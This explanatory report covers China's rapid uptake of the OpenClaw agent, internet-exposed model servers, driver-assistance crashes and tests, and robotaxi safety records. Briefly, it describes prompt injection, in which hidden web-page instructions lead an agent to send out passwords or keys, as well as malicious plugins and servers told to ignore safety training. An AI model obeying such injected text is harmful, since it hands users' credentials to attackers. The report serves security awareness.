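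By mid-March 2026, the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or a version of it, according to Fortune (2026). MiniMax offered MaxClaw, and Moonshot offered Kimi Claw. Several companies packaged their versions as one-click installers and replaced the underlying foreign model with a Chinese one. The agent was free, but each installation could bring a company a new customer for its model or servers.

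Local governments proposed subsidies to encourage people to adopt OpenClaw. Shenzhen's Longgang district published draft measures on 7 March, followed by the high-tech zones in Wuxi on 9 March and Hefei on 10 March. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counted six districts that drafted subsidies within a single week, with up to 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million) for one recipient. The measures were nearly identical and typically included free installation and help with computing costs.

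Longgang's two main offers were project subsidies of up to 2 million yuan and seed funding of up to 10 million yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for technical breakthroughs in fields such as robots and factory inspection, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* reports that Hefei planned to let developers test agents in public services, including health care.

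Wuxi's draft included a safety condition requiring cloud platforms that provide OpenClaw to block access to sensitive data directories, the journalist Eduardo Baptista reported. The rule is sensible for an agent on a company's server, but it does not cover someone who installs OpenClaw on a home or office computer.

### Warnings and bans

China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC, issued a warning on 10 March, three days after Longgang's draft. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the dangers include prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page trick the agent into sending an attacker passwords or access keys. The agent can also misunderstand an honest request and delete emails or business records.

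The emergency team also said that security checks had identified several plugins, the add-ons that give OpenClaw new abilities, as malicious or risky. These could steal keys or give an attacker lasting control of the computer. OpenClaw itself had known flaws, some serious. The industry ministry added that default or badly chosen settings could leave OpenClaw open to attack.

The emergency team said that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems, though CGTN's account gives no number of victims. The team advised users to keep the agent's control port off the public internet, run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its privileges, log its actions and avoid storing keys as plain text. An experienced system administrator could do all of this, but the free installation events were for people who needed an engineer's help to install the program, and they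 probably could not.

The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used their employer's network. According to Bloomberg's account, quoted in Slashdot's *China Moves To Curb OpenClaw AI Use At Banks, State Agencies*, other notices only required prior approval, and several instructed staff to report existing copies for a security check. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the central bank issued its own warning about AI in finance.

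These steps did not amount to a national ban. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* reports that the central government had issued no unified policy and seemed to tolerate local experiments despite its security concerns. On 14 March, four days after the emergency team's warning, Longgang held an OpenClaw conference at which Moonshot's engineers installed the agent for visitors free of charge.

Even so, officials responded to OpenClaw within days, while supervision of DeepSeek in hospitals was still unsettled after nine months. This may be partly because an uncontrolled agent in a bank threatens state secrets, and the government can order its agencies and companies to remove it. Judging whether a model gives good medical advice takes much longer.

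### Model servers left open to the internet

Hospitals and companies that run a model themselves also have to secure the server. Ollama is a popular free program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting makes it reachable from the internet, and unless the owner adds a login, anyone who finds the address can use the model.

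Three groups of researchers have counted such servers. Qi An Xin used its own system for mapping internet devices. The American security company UpGuard found about 7,000 in early 2025, according to Hackread's *7,000 Exposed Ollama APIs Leave DeepSeek AI Models Wide Open to Attack*. The largest survey is SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, conducted with Censys, a company that scans the internet.

| Survey | Method | Servers found | Main limit |
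|---|---|---|---|
| Qi An Xin, February 2025 | Internet mapping | 8,971, of which 6,449 were active | Countries not stated |
| Hackread on UpGuard, early 2025 | Search for exposed servers | About 7,000 | Early count, soon after R1's release |
| SentinelOne and Censys, published January 2026 | Repeated scans over 293 days | 175,108 in 130 countries | No count of servers without a login |

Qi An Xin reported that about 5,700 of the active servers (88.9%) required no login, so anyone could use them or delete their models. The company also described attackers who scanned automatically for open DeepSeek servers, used them for their own work and crashed some. This is one of the few documented harms in the episode, though the company did not say how many victims there were.

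The two early figures resemble snapshots, while SentinelOne and Censys counted every server they saw over almost ten months, so the three totals do not show that exposure grew twentyfold in a year. SentinelOne and Censys saw 36% of their servers only once. Some of these were probably brief experiments, and a home computer whose internet address changed could be counted more than once. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the sightings, and their number is the better measure of lasting exposure.

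China had the largest share of the 175,108 servers found in the scan, a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is more than 50,000 servers, but the total combines those run by hobbyists, universities and companies, so we can't tell from it how many belonged to hospitals or government offices. A hospital that keeps its model on a closed internal network would not appear in such a scan.

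SentinelOne considers the most dangerous servers to be those that can do more than write text. About 48% of servers advertised tool-calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. If such a server can also search its owner's documents, a stranger could ask it for any access keys they contain. At least 201 servers ran standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety training.

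The servers were also very similar. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count, and 48% of servers used the same format for compressing a model. SentinelOne warns that a flaw in how those compressed models handle certain text could affect much of the network at once, and no single company could repair it. Nobody has reported such a flaw, and SentinelOne sells security products, but it did measure the similarity between servers.

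### Who was supposed to check?

A developer such as DeepSeek knows its model best, but it cannot see when downloaded copies produce a run of wrong diagnoses, and it has no list of hospitals to warn if it finds a fault.

A hospital knows its patients and can see mistakes, but it usually lacks the skill to test a language model. A proper test needs several hundred past cases with reliable answers and specialists to judge the model's responses without knowing their source, and the hospital must repeat the whole test after each update. Jiang and colleagues think a gap in knowledge leads Chinese hospitals to underestimate the risks specific to language models.

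The officials above them could require such tests. But officials can easily announce and count installations, and careful evaluation mainly delays them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also place most duties on the companies that provide the technology and far fewer on the hospital that runs it, even though the providers have little contact with a private installation. SentinelOne describes a similar pattern among exposed servers as a "governance inversion," in which responsibility is spread across thousands of operators who all depend on models from a few developers.

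OpenClaw divides responsibility further. One person wrote the agent, a company made the language model, strangers wrote the plugins, and a cloud company or local official may have arranged the installation. The Chinese cloud versions could reduce this problem, because a company that hosts the agent can install security updates and watch for attacks. But their main selling point was that data stayed in China, which does not by itself stop prompt injection or malicious plugins.

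### Privacy and the shortage of specialists

Running a model inside the hospital keeps patient records on the hospital's own machines, whereas using a closed model requires staff to send them to an outside company. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), written by three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, recommends DeepSeek partly for this reason and partly because it is cheap. The PLA General Hospital, a leading military hospital, requires that data never leave the building, according to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*. At least 37 of the 58 installations in Jiang and colleagues' survey were private ones of this kind.

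Local hosting keeps records away from the developer but makes the hospital responsible for securing them. A large hospital with a good computing department can do that, but a small clinic that leaves its server open would be safer using a reputable cloud service.

The other argument for quick adoption is that many patients have no specialist to see. Wang and Zhou call the shortage of medical resources a long-standing structural problem in China. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis in 75 of 100 cases. It could help a great deal in a rural clinic whose staff get 60 right, but it would do harm in a department whose specialists get 90 right if they deferred to it. The decision to allow or ban a model should therefore depend on how its accuracy compares with that of the staff at each site, not on its score in a study alone.

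The models went first to major hospitals, which weakens this argument. The best-documented installations are in China's top 100 hospitals, which have the most specialists, and over half of the hospitals in Wang and Zhou's count were tertiary. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* also cautions that the methods of large hospitals may not suit most others. The clinics with the most to gain are the least able to test a model or secure its server. A regional health authority could solve much of that problem by testing one version for all of them.

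### Competition or ordinary haste

It is plausible but unproven that competition caused the lack of testing in hospitals. Jiang and colleagues, drawing on the JAMA article, describe social media pressure to adopt DeepSeek quickly or look technologically backward. They are informed researchers, but they don't cite internal records to support this judgement. An American newsletter claimed that China's health commission had ordered every tertiary hospital to adopt AI by 2025, but Wang and Zhou found no such order. Hospitals chose to install the models, and a free, capable and suddenly famous product would have appealed to them even without rivals.

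It is also uncertain how many of these hospitals skipped testing they should have done. Testing a diagnostic tool before using it on patients is normal medical practice, so a hospital that let DeepSeek suggest diagnoses without a test skipped an established step, while one that used it only to book appointments probably did not. The announcements include only what hospitals chose to publish, so a hospital that didn't mention testing may still have done it.

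The evidence of rivalry is strongest among local officials. The official in the eastern province said that one must keep talking about AI, "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Cheng interprets the six packages in one week as competition between districts, and their near-identical contents support that. The timing could also have other explanations, because the national legislature was in session and promoting AI, so every district received the same signal at once, and local experiments have long been part of Chinese policymaking, according to The Wire China. Longgang's conference is the clearest sign that promotion took priority over caution, because the national warning was already public. How careless the conference was depends on the security settings that Moonshot's engineers chose.

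The hospitals and districts were competing to be seen as modern or to attract start-ups, a different prize from the one in most economic models of AI races. DeepSeek and OpenClaw's creator did not need to skip a test to win these users. If the software failed, patients and computer users would suffer much of the harm.

Ordinary haste is enough to explain the exposed servers, since an owner could expose one by changing a single setting and forgetting about it. UpGuard found R1 on badly configured machines around the world within days of its release. Almost 70% of the servers in the later survey were outside China, where Chinese officials were not counting installations. More than half were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which include home connections.

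## Free driver assistance in Chinese cars

A hospital that downloads DeepSeek takes over responsibility for it, but a carmaker designs the whole product and can stay connected to it after the sale. In February 2025, BYD, the world's largest maker of electric cars, made its "God's Eye" driver-assistance system standard on 21 models at no extra cost. The cheapest was the Seagull, a small car priced at about $9,555, according to Lim (2025, *BYD expands ‘God’s Eye’ intelligent driving into its entry level cars*). BYD had previously offered assisted driving only in models above $30,000.

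Shares in Li Auto, Xpeng and Geely fell by 6%, 9% and 10% the next day because investors expected a price war. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that Geely and another rival, Chery, hurried to keep pace.

BYD also had its own reasons to fit the system so widely. Driving software is expensive to develop, and KrASIA's *After a fatal SU7 crash, China reins in "smart driving" hype* explains that carmakers see large sales as the only way to recover that cost. Each car also supplies data for improving the software. Huang's *BYD reignites price war after smart driving campaign fails to spark demand* reports that by September 2025, God's Eye was running in 1.7 million cars, which together produced data from more than 110 million kilometres of driving a day. This data is one of the advantages of early release that Choi and colleagues described.

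### What the driver still has to do

God's Eye and its main Chinese rivals are "Level 2" systems. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible for the driving and must always watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, drivers may look away under certain conditions until the car signals them to take over. Most of the advertising was for a Level 2 function called Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which follows a planned route along a highway, changes lanes and takes exits. More advanced versions also work on city streets.

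Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate and simpler function. It stays in the background and brakes only when a collision seems imminent.

Cheap and expensive versions of driver assistance differ mainly in their sensors. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. Cameras cost less, but the software has to work out distances from images, which is harder at night. At launch, BYD's God's Eye A had three lidars and God's Eye B had at least one. God's Eye C, the version in most of the cheap cars, had none and relied on cameras and radar.

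Xiaomi, a phone maker that began selling cars in 2024, divided its range similarly. Its standard SU7 sedan had cameras but no lidar, while the Pro, Max and Ultra versions had both. KrASIA reports that lidar prices had fallen to as little as 1,000 yuan ($140), but even that was significant to companies competing on price. Buyers of the cheapest cars therefore got the weakest sensors, often under the same brand name as the better system.

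### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, three students were travelling through Anhui province to a civil-service exam in a standard SU7. Roadworks had closed one side of the highway near Tongling, and barriers diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. Zhu, in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*, gives the log that Xiaomi released three days later:

| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
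|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA switched on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left by 22 degrees, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering 1 degree to the right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits a concrete barrier at an estimated 97 km/h |
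| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call starts |

The car then caught fire, and all three students died.

The obstacle warning came about 64 metres before the barrier, according to xdplus.cn's *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025). At 116 km/h, a car covers that distance in two seconds and would need roughly 65 metres to stop, even with instant, hard braking on a dry road. A driver who reacted after one second and then braked fully would still have hit the barrier at about 80 km/h, unless there was room to steer around it. The driver therefore responded quickly, and harder braking would have slowed the impact but not prevented it.

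Zhu Xichan, who teaches automotive engineering at Tongji University, said a distracted driver needs at least ten seconds to regain attention, according to a report from the news site The Paper, republished by Wenxuecity (2025). At the car's speed, the warning would have had to come more than 320 metres before the barrier. 南方都市报's *小米SU7事故后* (2025) notes that Chinese rules did not settle who was responsible when a driver failed to respond in time to a system's request to take over.

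Automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not help either. Xiaomi said the SU7's AEB did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. Zhang Kangkang, who has a doctorate in automotive engineering from Tsinghua University, told The Paper that most AEB systems react mainly to vehicles, two-wheelers and pedestrians. If roadside barriers also triggered the brakes, cars might stop suddenly on highway bends and cause other crashes. The AEB seems to have worked as Xiaomi designed it, but few owners would have known its limits.

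Nearly everything known about those last seconds comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how people understood them. The police were still investigating in early April, and no official finding on the cause appears to have followed. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 standard SU7s because their highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations. The recall was an official acknowledgement of a defect in the same function on the same model, but not a finding about this crash.

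Some experts blamed the lack of lidar, since a construction zone at night is difficult for cameras. Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, thought the problem was a lack of communication between the road and the car, because the driving system should have received navigation data about the roadworks. The families also asked whether the doors had locked and trapped the students. Gizmochina (2025) reports that Xiaomi could not say because it had not been given access to the car.

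### What the advertising promised

At the SU7's launch, Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, had listed "construction avoidance" among the car's highway functions. Nobody has shown that the driver knew of this claim, but xdplus.cn reports that she was using NOA as usual that night and had previously driven the car from Hubei to Guangdong.

The Paper found executives at other carmakers making bolder claims. They described answering emails on the way to work or holding meetings while driving, and compared the software to a hired driver. All of these claims encouraged drivers to use a Level 2 system in ways it does not allow.

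eNCA's *Smart driving new front in China car wars despite fatal crash* quotes Zhang Yu of the consultancy Automotive Foresight as saying that the crash "was not related to tech or the system itself" but to ignorance of what driver assistance can do. The log partly supports this view, since the car had twice warned the driver to pay attention. But the system also had a technical limit, because it detected the barrier only two seconds away at highway speed. Companies that advertised construction avoidance or emailing at the wheel also contributed to that ignorance.

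Buyers reacted at once, and orders for the SU7 fell from 83,400 in March to 35,600 in April, according to Fortune (2025). The effect did not last, and Xiaomi still delivered more than 240,000 SU7s over the year.

### Dongchedi's road tests

In July 2025, the car website Dongchedi, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, published tests of 36 cars that it had run with the state broadcaster CCTV. The testers closed a real highway and used mannequins and mock vehicles to recreate 15 typical accident scenarios, some on the highway and some in a city. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives the totals:

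| Setting | Scenarios | Runs | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 36 cars | 6 | 183 | 44 | 24% |
| City, 26 cars | 9 | 233 | 103 | 44% |

iChongqing reports that 15 models passed none of their highway scenarios. In the one closest to the SU7 crash, a construction site at night with trucks, 47% of cars avoided the danger. When a mannequin of a child ran into the road, 58% stopped in time.

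Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) wrongly reports "216 crashes" in its headline. That number equals 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, but the cars made only 183 highway runs and passed 44 of them. Not every failure was a crash either, since a car also failed if it braked too hard, according to TeslaMagz, a Tesla fan site.

Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best, each passing five of six highway scenarios, while several brands had no model that passed more than three. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that Tesla charged about $9,000 for its system in China, while BYD and Xiaomi charged nothing extra. Lidar alone did not explain the results. Tesla relies on cameras, while the SU7 Ultra has lidar and passed only one scenario, according to ChinaEVHome's *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (2025). TeslaMagz lists one pass in four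 for the BYD Seagull and three in six for BYD's far more expensive Z9GT. These results fit the difference in equipment, but they come from very few runs.

The results caused an argument in China. HIMA, a group of brands that use Huawei's technology, dismissed the test and declined to discuss its scores. Tesla came first but said rankings were not the goal. Dongchedi described the project as public education about driver assistance.

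The main weakness of the design was that each car attempted each scenario only once. A car with an even chance of passing each time would pass at least five of six about 11% of the time, so luck could easily change one model's rank, but it could not explain 139 failures in 183 runs. The 24% pass rate means that drivers cannot count on the software when they most need help. It does not measure how often these cars fail in ordinary traffic, because the scenarios were deliberately dangerous.

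Later in 2025, the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute tested more than 40 popular models and found that the technology had improved significantly overall, according to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025). Its tests used different scenarios from Dongchedi's, so the two sets of results can't be compared to measure the improvement.

### The official response

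After the crash, China's industry ministry called in the leading carmakers and told them to test their systems rigorously, define the limits of each function and stop exaggerating in advertisements. KrASIA, citing people who attended, reports that the ministry also banned some marketing terms, parking functions that remove the driver's control, and public road tests. The ban on road tests was probably meant to stop carmakers from trying out unfinished software on customers, since the later national standard requires road trials.

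Press reports said that the ministry would also restrict improvements through remote software updates. These updates let a carmaker sell a car first and finish its software later, which is attractive when rivals launch new functions every few months. They are also the fastest way to fix a fault, and Xiaomi used one to repair the cars in its September recall. The safest rule would allow quick repairs but require full testing of new functions.

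The advertising changed within weeks. Xiaomi replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" on the SU7's product page and did not mention driver assistance at its stand at the Shanghai motor show in late April.

Changes to the cars took longer. In March 2026, Xiaomi launched a redesigned SU7 with lidar as standard and mechanical door handles, according to Caixin's *Xiaomi Revamps SU7 With Safety Upgrades After Fatal Crashes* (2026). Materials cost about 20,000 yuan more per car, but Xiaomi raised the price by only 4,000 yuan. Competition seems to have favoured safety here, because public worry about two fatal crashes gave Xiaomi a reason to pay for better equipment. The second crash, in October 2025, mainly concerned doors that would not open after a power failure, and police suspected the driver was drunk.

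A mandatory national standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, followed in the summer of 2026. It covers basic single-lane and multi-lane systems, as well as NOA. Carmakers must pass track tests, road trials and a document review, record driving data, and provide user training, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). The ministry had begun work on the standard in 2024, so the SU7 crash did not prompt it, though the crash may have influenced its content.

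As of December 2026, the standard is final but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, almost two years after BYD made God's Eye free. In the first part of 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China already had combined driver assistance and more than 30% had NOA, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). China issued a separate standard for autonomous driving systems in August, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

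### BYD's promise to pay for accidents

On 28 May 2026, BYD promised to pay for accidents that its cars cause while using God's Eye on city streets. The offer lasts one year, starting at delivery for new owners of cars with God's Eye A or B and at a software upgrade for existing owners. It covers repairs, injuries and damage to other people's property, has no upper limit and does not affect the owner's insurance premium, according to 财经网's *比亚迪率先承诺为城市领航安全兜底 开创全民城市领航时代* (2026).

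*不只是“有没有兜底”，辅助驾驶责任承接进入新阶段* (独家引擎, 2026), a commentary favourable to BYD, compares it with other Chinese carmakers. They offer insurance for assisted driving, but the owner's normal policy usually pays first and the extra cover has a limit. The commentary also notes that drivers of Level 2 cars remain responsible for their driving.

The promise gives BYD a financial reason to test. In an invented example, covered cars cause 2,000 accidents a year at an average cost of 20,000 yuan. BYD would pay 40 million yuan a year, and extra testing that halved the number of accidents would save it 20 million. Without the promise, owners and their insurers would bear most of those costs.

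The conditions narrow this incentive considerably. BYD pays only if the owner was using the function according to the rules and the car was at fault. 独家引擎 adds that the fault must come from the driver assistance, which could lead to disputes when a driver takes over a second before a collision. The promise does not cover highway driving or God's Eye C, the version in most of the cheap cars. If BYD had sold the SU7 that crashed near Tongling, the promise would not have applied, because the car had no lidar-based system and was on a highway.

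BYD may also have made the promise because it already expected few claims. It had offered similar cover for automatic parking in July 2025 and says parking accidents have since been close to zero. If BYD did expect few claims, the promise is useful evidence to buyers of its confidence but did not cause the testing behind it. Tessier (2026) raised doubts about the system's reliability in *BYD et les limites de l’Œil de Dieu*, less than two weeks after the announcement.

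Another purpose was to get people to use the software more. Zhang, Park and Li (2026) report in *BYD Steps up Push of 'God's Eye' Assisted Driving System* that BYD was trying to build trust while its profits were falling. By BYD's figures, the share of owners using the parking function rose from 21% to 93% after the parking promise. A parking mistake usually dents a bumper, but a driver who trusts the car too much on a busy street could kill someone, and payment after an accident does not make that driver more attentive.

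### Emergency braking and overconfident drivers

The best evidence that driver assistance improves safety is for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, has found that cars with AEB have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as similar cars without it. The institute has found little evidence that continuous steering and speed control, the part that carmakers advertise most, prevents further crashes.

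Fitting both functions to millions of cheap cars could still reduce total harm. Suppose a million cars without AEB have 1,000 serious crashes a year, of which 300 are front-to-rear. If AEB prevents half of those, 850 crashes remain. If 170 of the remaining crashes happen on journeys where drivers would switch on NOA, overconfidence would have to raise that number by almost 90%, to 320, to cancel the benefit of AEB.

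But a carmaker doesn't have to accept this trade, because it can fit AEB without NOA. Competition had spread this valuable safety feature to cheap cars, but it later led BYD to remove it from some of them. In October 2025, after weak September sales, BYD cut prices on entry-level versions of the Qin L and Song Pro by removing both God's Eye C and AEB, according to Huang. Many buyers had already chosen cheaper versions without driver assistance to save about 9,000 yuan.

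Overconfidence is harder to measure than crashes. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These differences suggest that design and marketing affect how much people trust a system, though the three brands also attract different buyers.

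上观新闻's *我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025) describes how a professional tester, Kang Lin, handles the same problem. On an elevated road near Shanghai, a "slow" sign had lost its lettering and showed only a ring of flashing red lights. Kang guessed that the car would mistake it for a red traffic light and had a foot ready over the accelerator. The car braked hard at 90 km/h, and Kang overrode it before anyone could hit it from behind. An ordinary owner whose car had gone months without such a mistake would probably not have been ready.

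Better software makes this problem worse in one respect. Suppose a system needs its driver to intervene every 1,000 kilometres, and an alert driver fails to do so once in 1,000 times. That gives one crash per million kilometres. An improved version needs intervention only every 100,000 kilometres, but its driver has stopped paying close attention and fails once in 20 times. That gives one crash per two million kilometres, so the car is only twice as safe even though the software is 100 times more reliable.

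Lin Zhigui, an engineer at the carmaker SAIC-GM-Wuling, argued after the SU7 crash that driver assistance improves safety when people know its limits, according to a China Newsweek article that Wenxuecity (2025) republished. That is plausible, but the benefit depends on carmakers explaining those limits as clearly as they advertise the functions.

### Did carmakers cut corners?

In the clearest case, BYD removed automatic emergency braking (AEB), which has well-established safety benefits, from its cheaper cars to lower prices in a price war. Nobody has reported how many crashes followed, but if those cars brake no better than other cars without AEB, their owners will have more front-to-rear collisions than they would have had with it.

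The exaggerated advertising also meets the test. Telling drivers about a product's limits is an established safety step, and many companies weakened it by suggesting that people could work while driving. Tom Nunlist of the consultancy Trivium China told the news agency AFP that the price war had made companies "desperate to find any way to set themselves apart". This is an informed outside opinion, not evidence from a company's records. It is plausible but unproven that the advertising contributed to the SU7 crash, because nobody knows what the driver had seen or believed.

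It is less clear that carmakers skipped tests. China had no mandatory safety standard for these systems, and a poor result in Dongchedi's scenarios does not show which tests a company ran before release. The company may have found the same failures and released the system anyway because it considered the driver responsible. The ministry's demand for rigorous testing suggests officials were dissatisfied with existing practice.

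Leaving out lidar saved money, but given Tesla's results, it is hard to say that a camera-only design in itself amounts to skipping a safety step. BYD's free offer also can't explain the design of the SU7 that crashed, because the owner took delivery in October 2024, four months before BYD's announcement. Xiaomi was already under price pressure when the car was delivered, and its car business lost an average of 45,000 yuan per vehicle in 2024.

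## Robotaxi fleets

A car with God's Eye needs a driver who watches the road, but a robotaxi has no driver. It is a "Level 4" vehicle, meaning the software does all the driving under certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city. The operator usually owns the cars, monitors them remotely and can update or withdraw all of them within hours. But cars in one fleet share software, remote staff and data links, so a single fault can stop many at once.

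### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Alphabet, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). She survived with serious injuries.

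The car moved because its software mistook the crash for a side collision and pulled over (Fortune, 2024). Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump because it clears the road, but here it caused further harm. Any other Cruise car could have made the same mistake, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November.

Cruise briefed regulators the day after the crash. It tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it. According to Cruise's summary of the later investigation, some officials therefore did not see the dragging, and Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud.

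Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). It found no intent to deceive, and OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the firm considered Cruise's silence just short of concealment. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Managers had focused on correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. Carscoops adds that Cruise failed to gather information from key witnesses and disbanded its response team soon after the crash.

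The case that rivalry with Waymo was the cause is weak. The firm's list of causes does not include it, and Cruise would have wanted to protect its reputation even without a rival. Competition may still have mattered, because bad publicity does more harm to a company that is trying to win permits and riders ahead of a rival.

Cruise may also have been less safe than Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco than for Waymo's, although the data covered only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo.

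California's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew Cruise's driverless permit before the end of October. The state's utilities commission, which regulates taxi services, could have fined Cruise $1.5 million, and the company offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 in a criminal case and admitted that it had filed a false report, which casts doubt on the law firm's finding about intent.

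These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and eight other senior figures left, and it cut 24% of its staff. General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is now the largest American operator and publishes the most data. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. According to Waymo's summary, they found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

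By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
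| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

The intervals are approximate. They are based on the crash counts and do not account for any error in the human benchmark rate.

The result has been stable as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, notes that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, when the service was much smaller.

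The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general.

The most useful check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), because Waymo did not take part in the analysis. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS first removed duplicate reports and minor incidents that a typical driver would not have reported to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 68% lower,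 with a rough 95% interval of 60% to 76%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police records in the counties where it operates. It excludes motorways, on which its cars have driven little, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where they drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. That correction raises the human injury-crash rate by almost half, but without it the estimated reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

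The weighting by neighbourhood makes more difference. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds there. These figures cover different crashes and different years, but Waymo also assumes in its benchmark that humans driving where its cars drive in San Francisco would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Some adjustment is right because busy streets are more dangerous, but the size of Waymo's advantage in a particular city depends heavily on that adjustment. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was very small.

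The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or in old cars, so a careful driver in a new car is a harder standard to beat. Waymo says it aims to measure its cars' effect on roads as they are now. Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with recent models, which have better safety equipment, and still found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers, so Waymo's cars can't be compared with them directly.

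Robotaxis also spend much of their time empty, when nobody inside can be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's best reply is that airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that open them have fallen by 82% too. Empty cars therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

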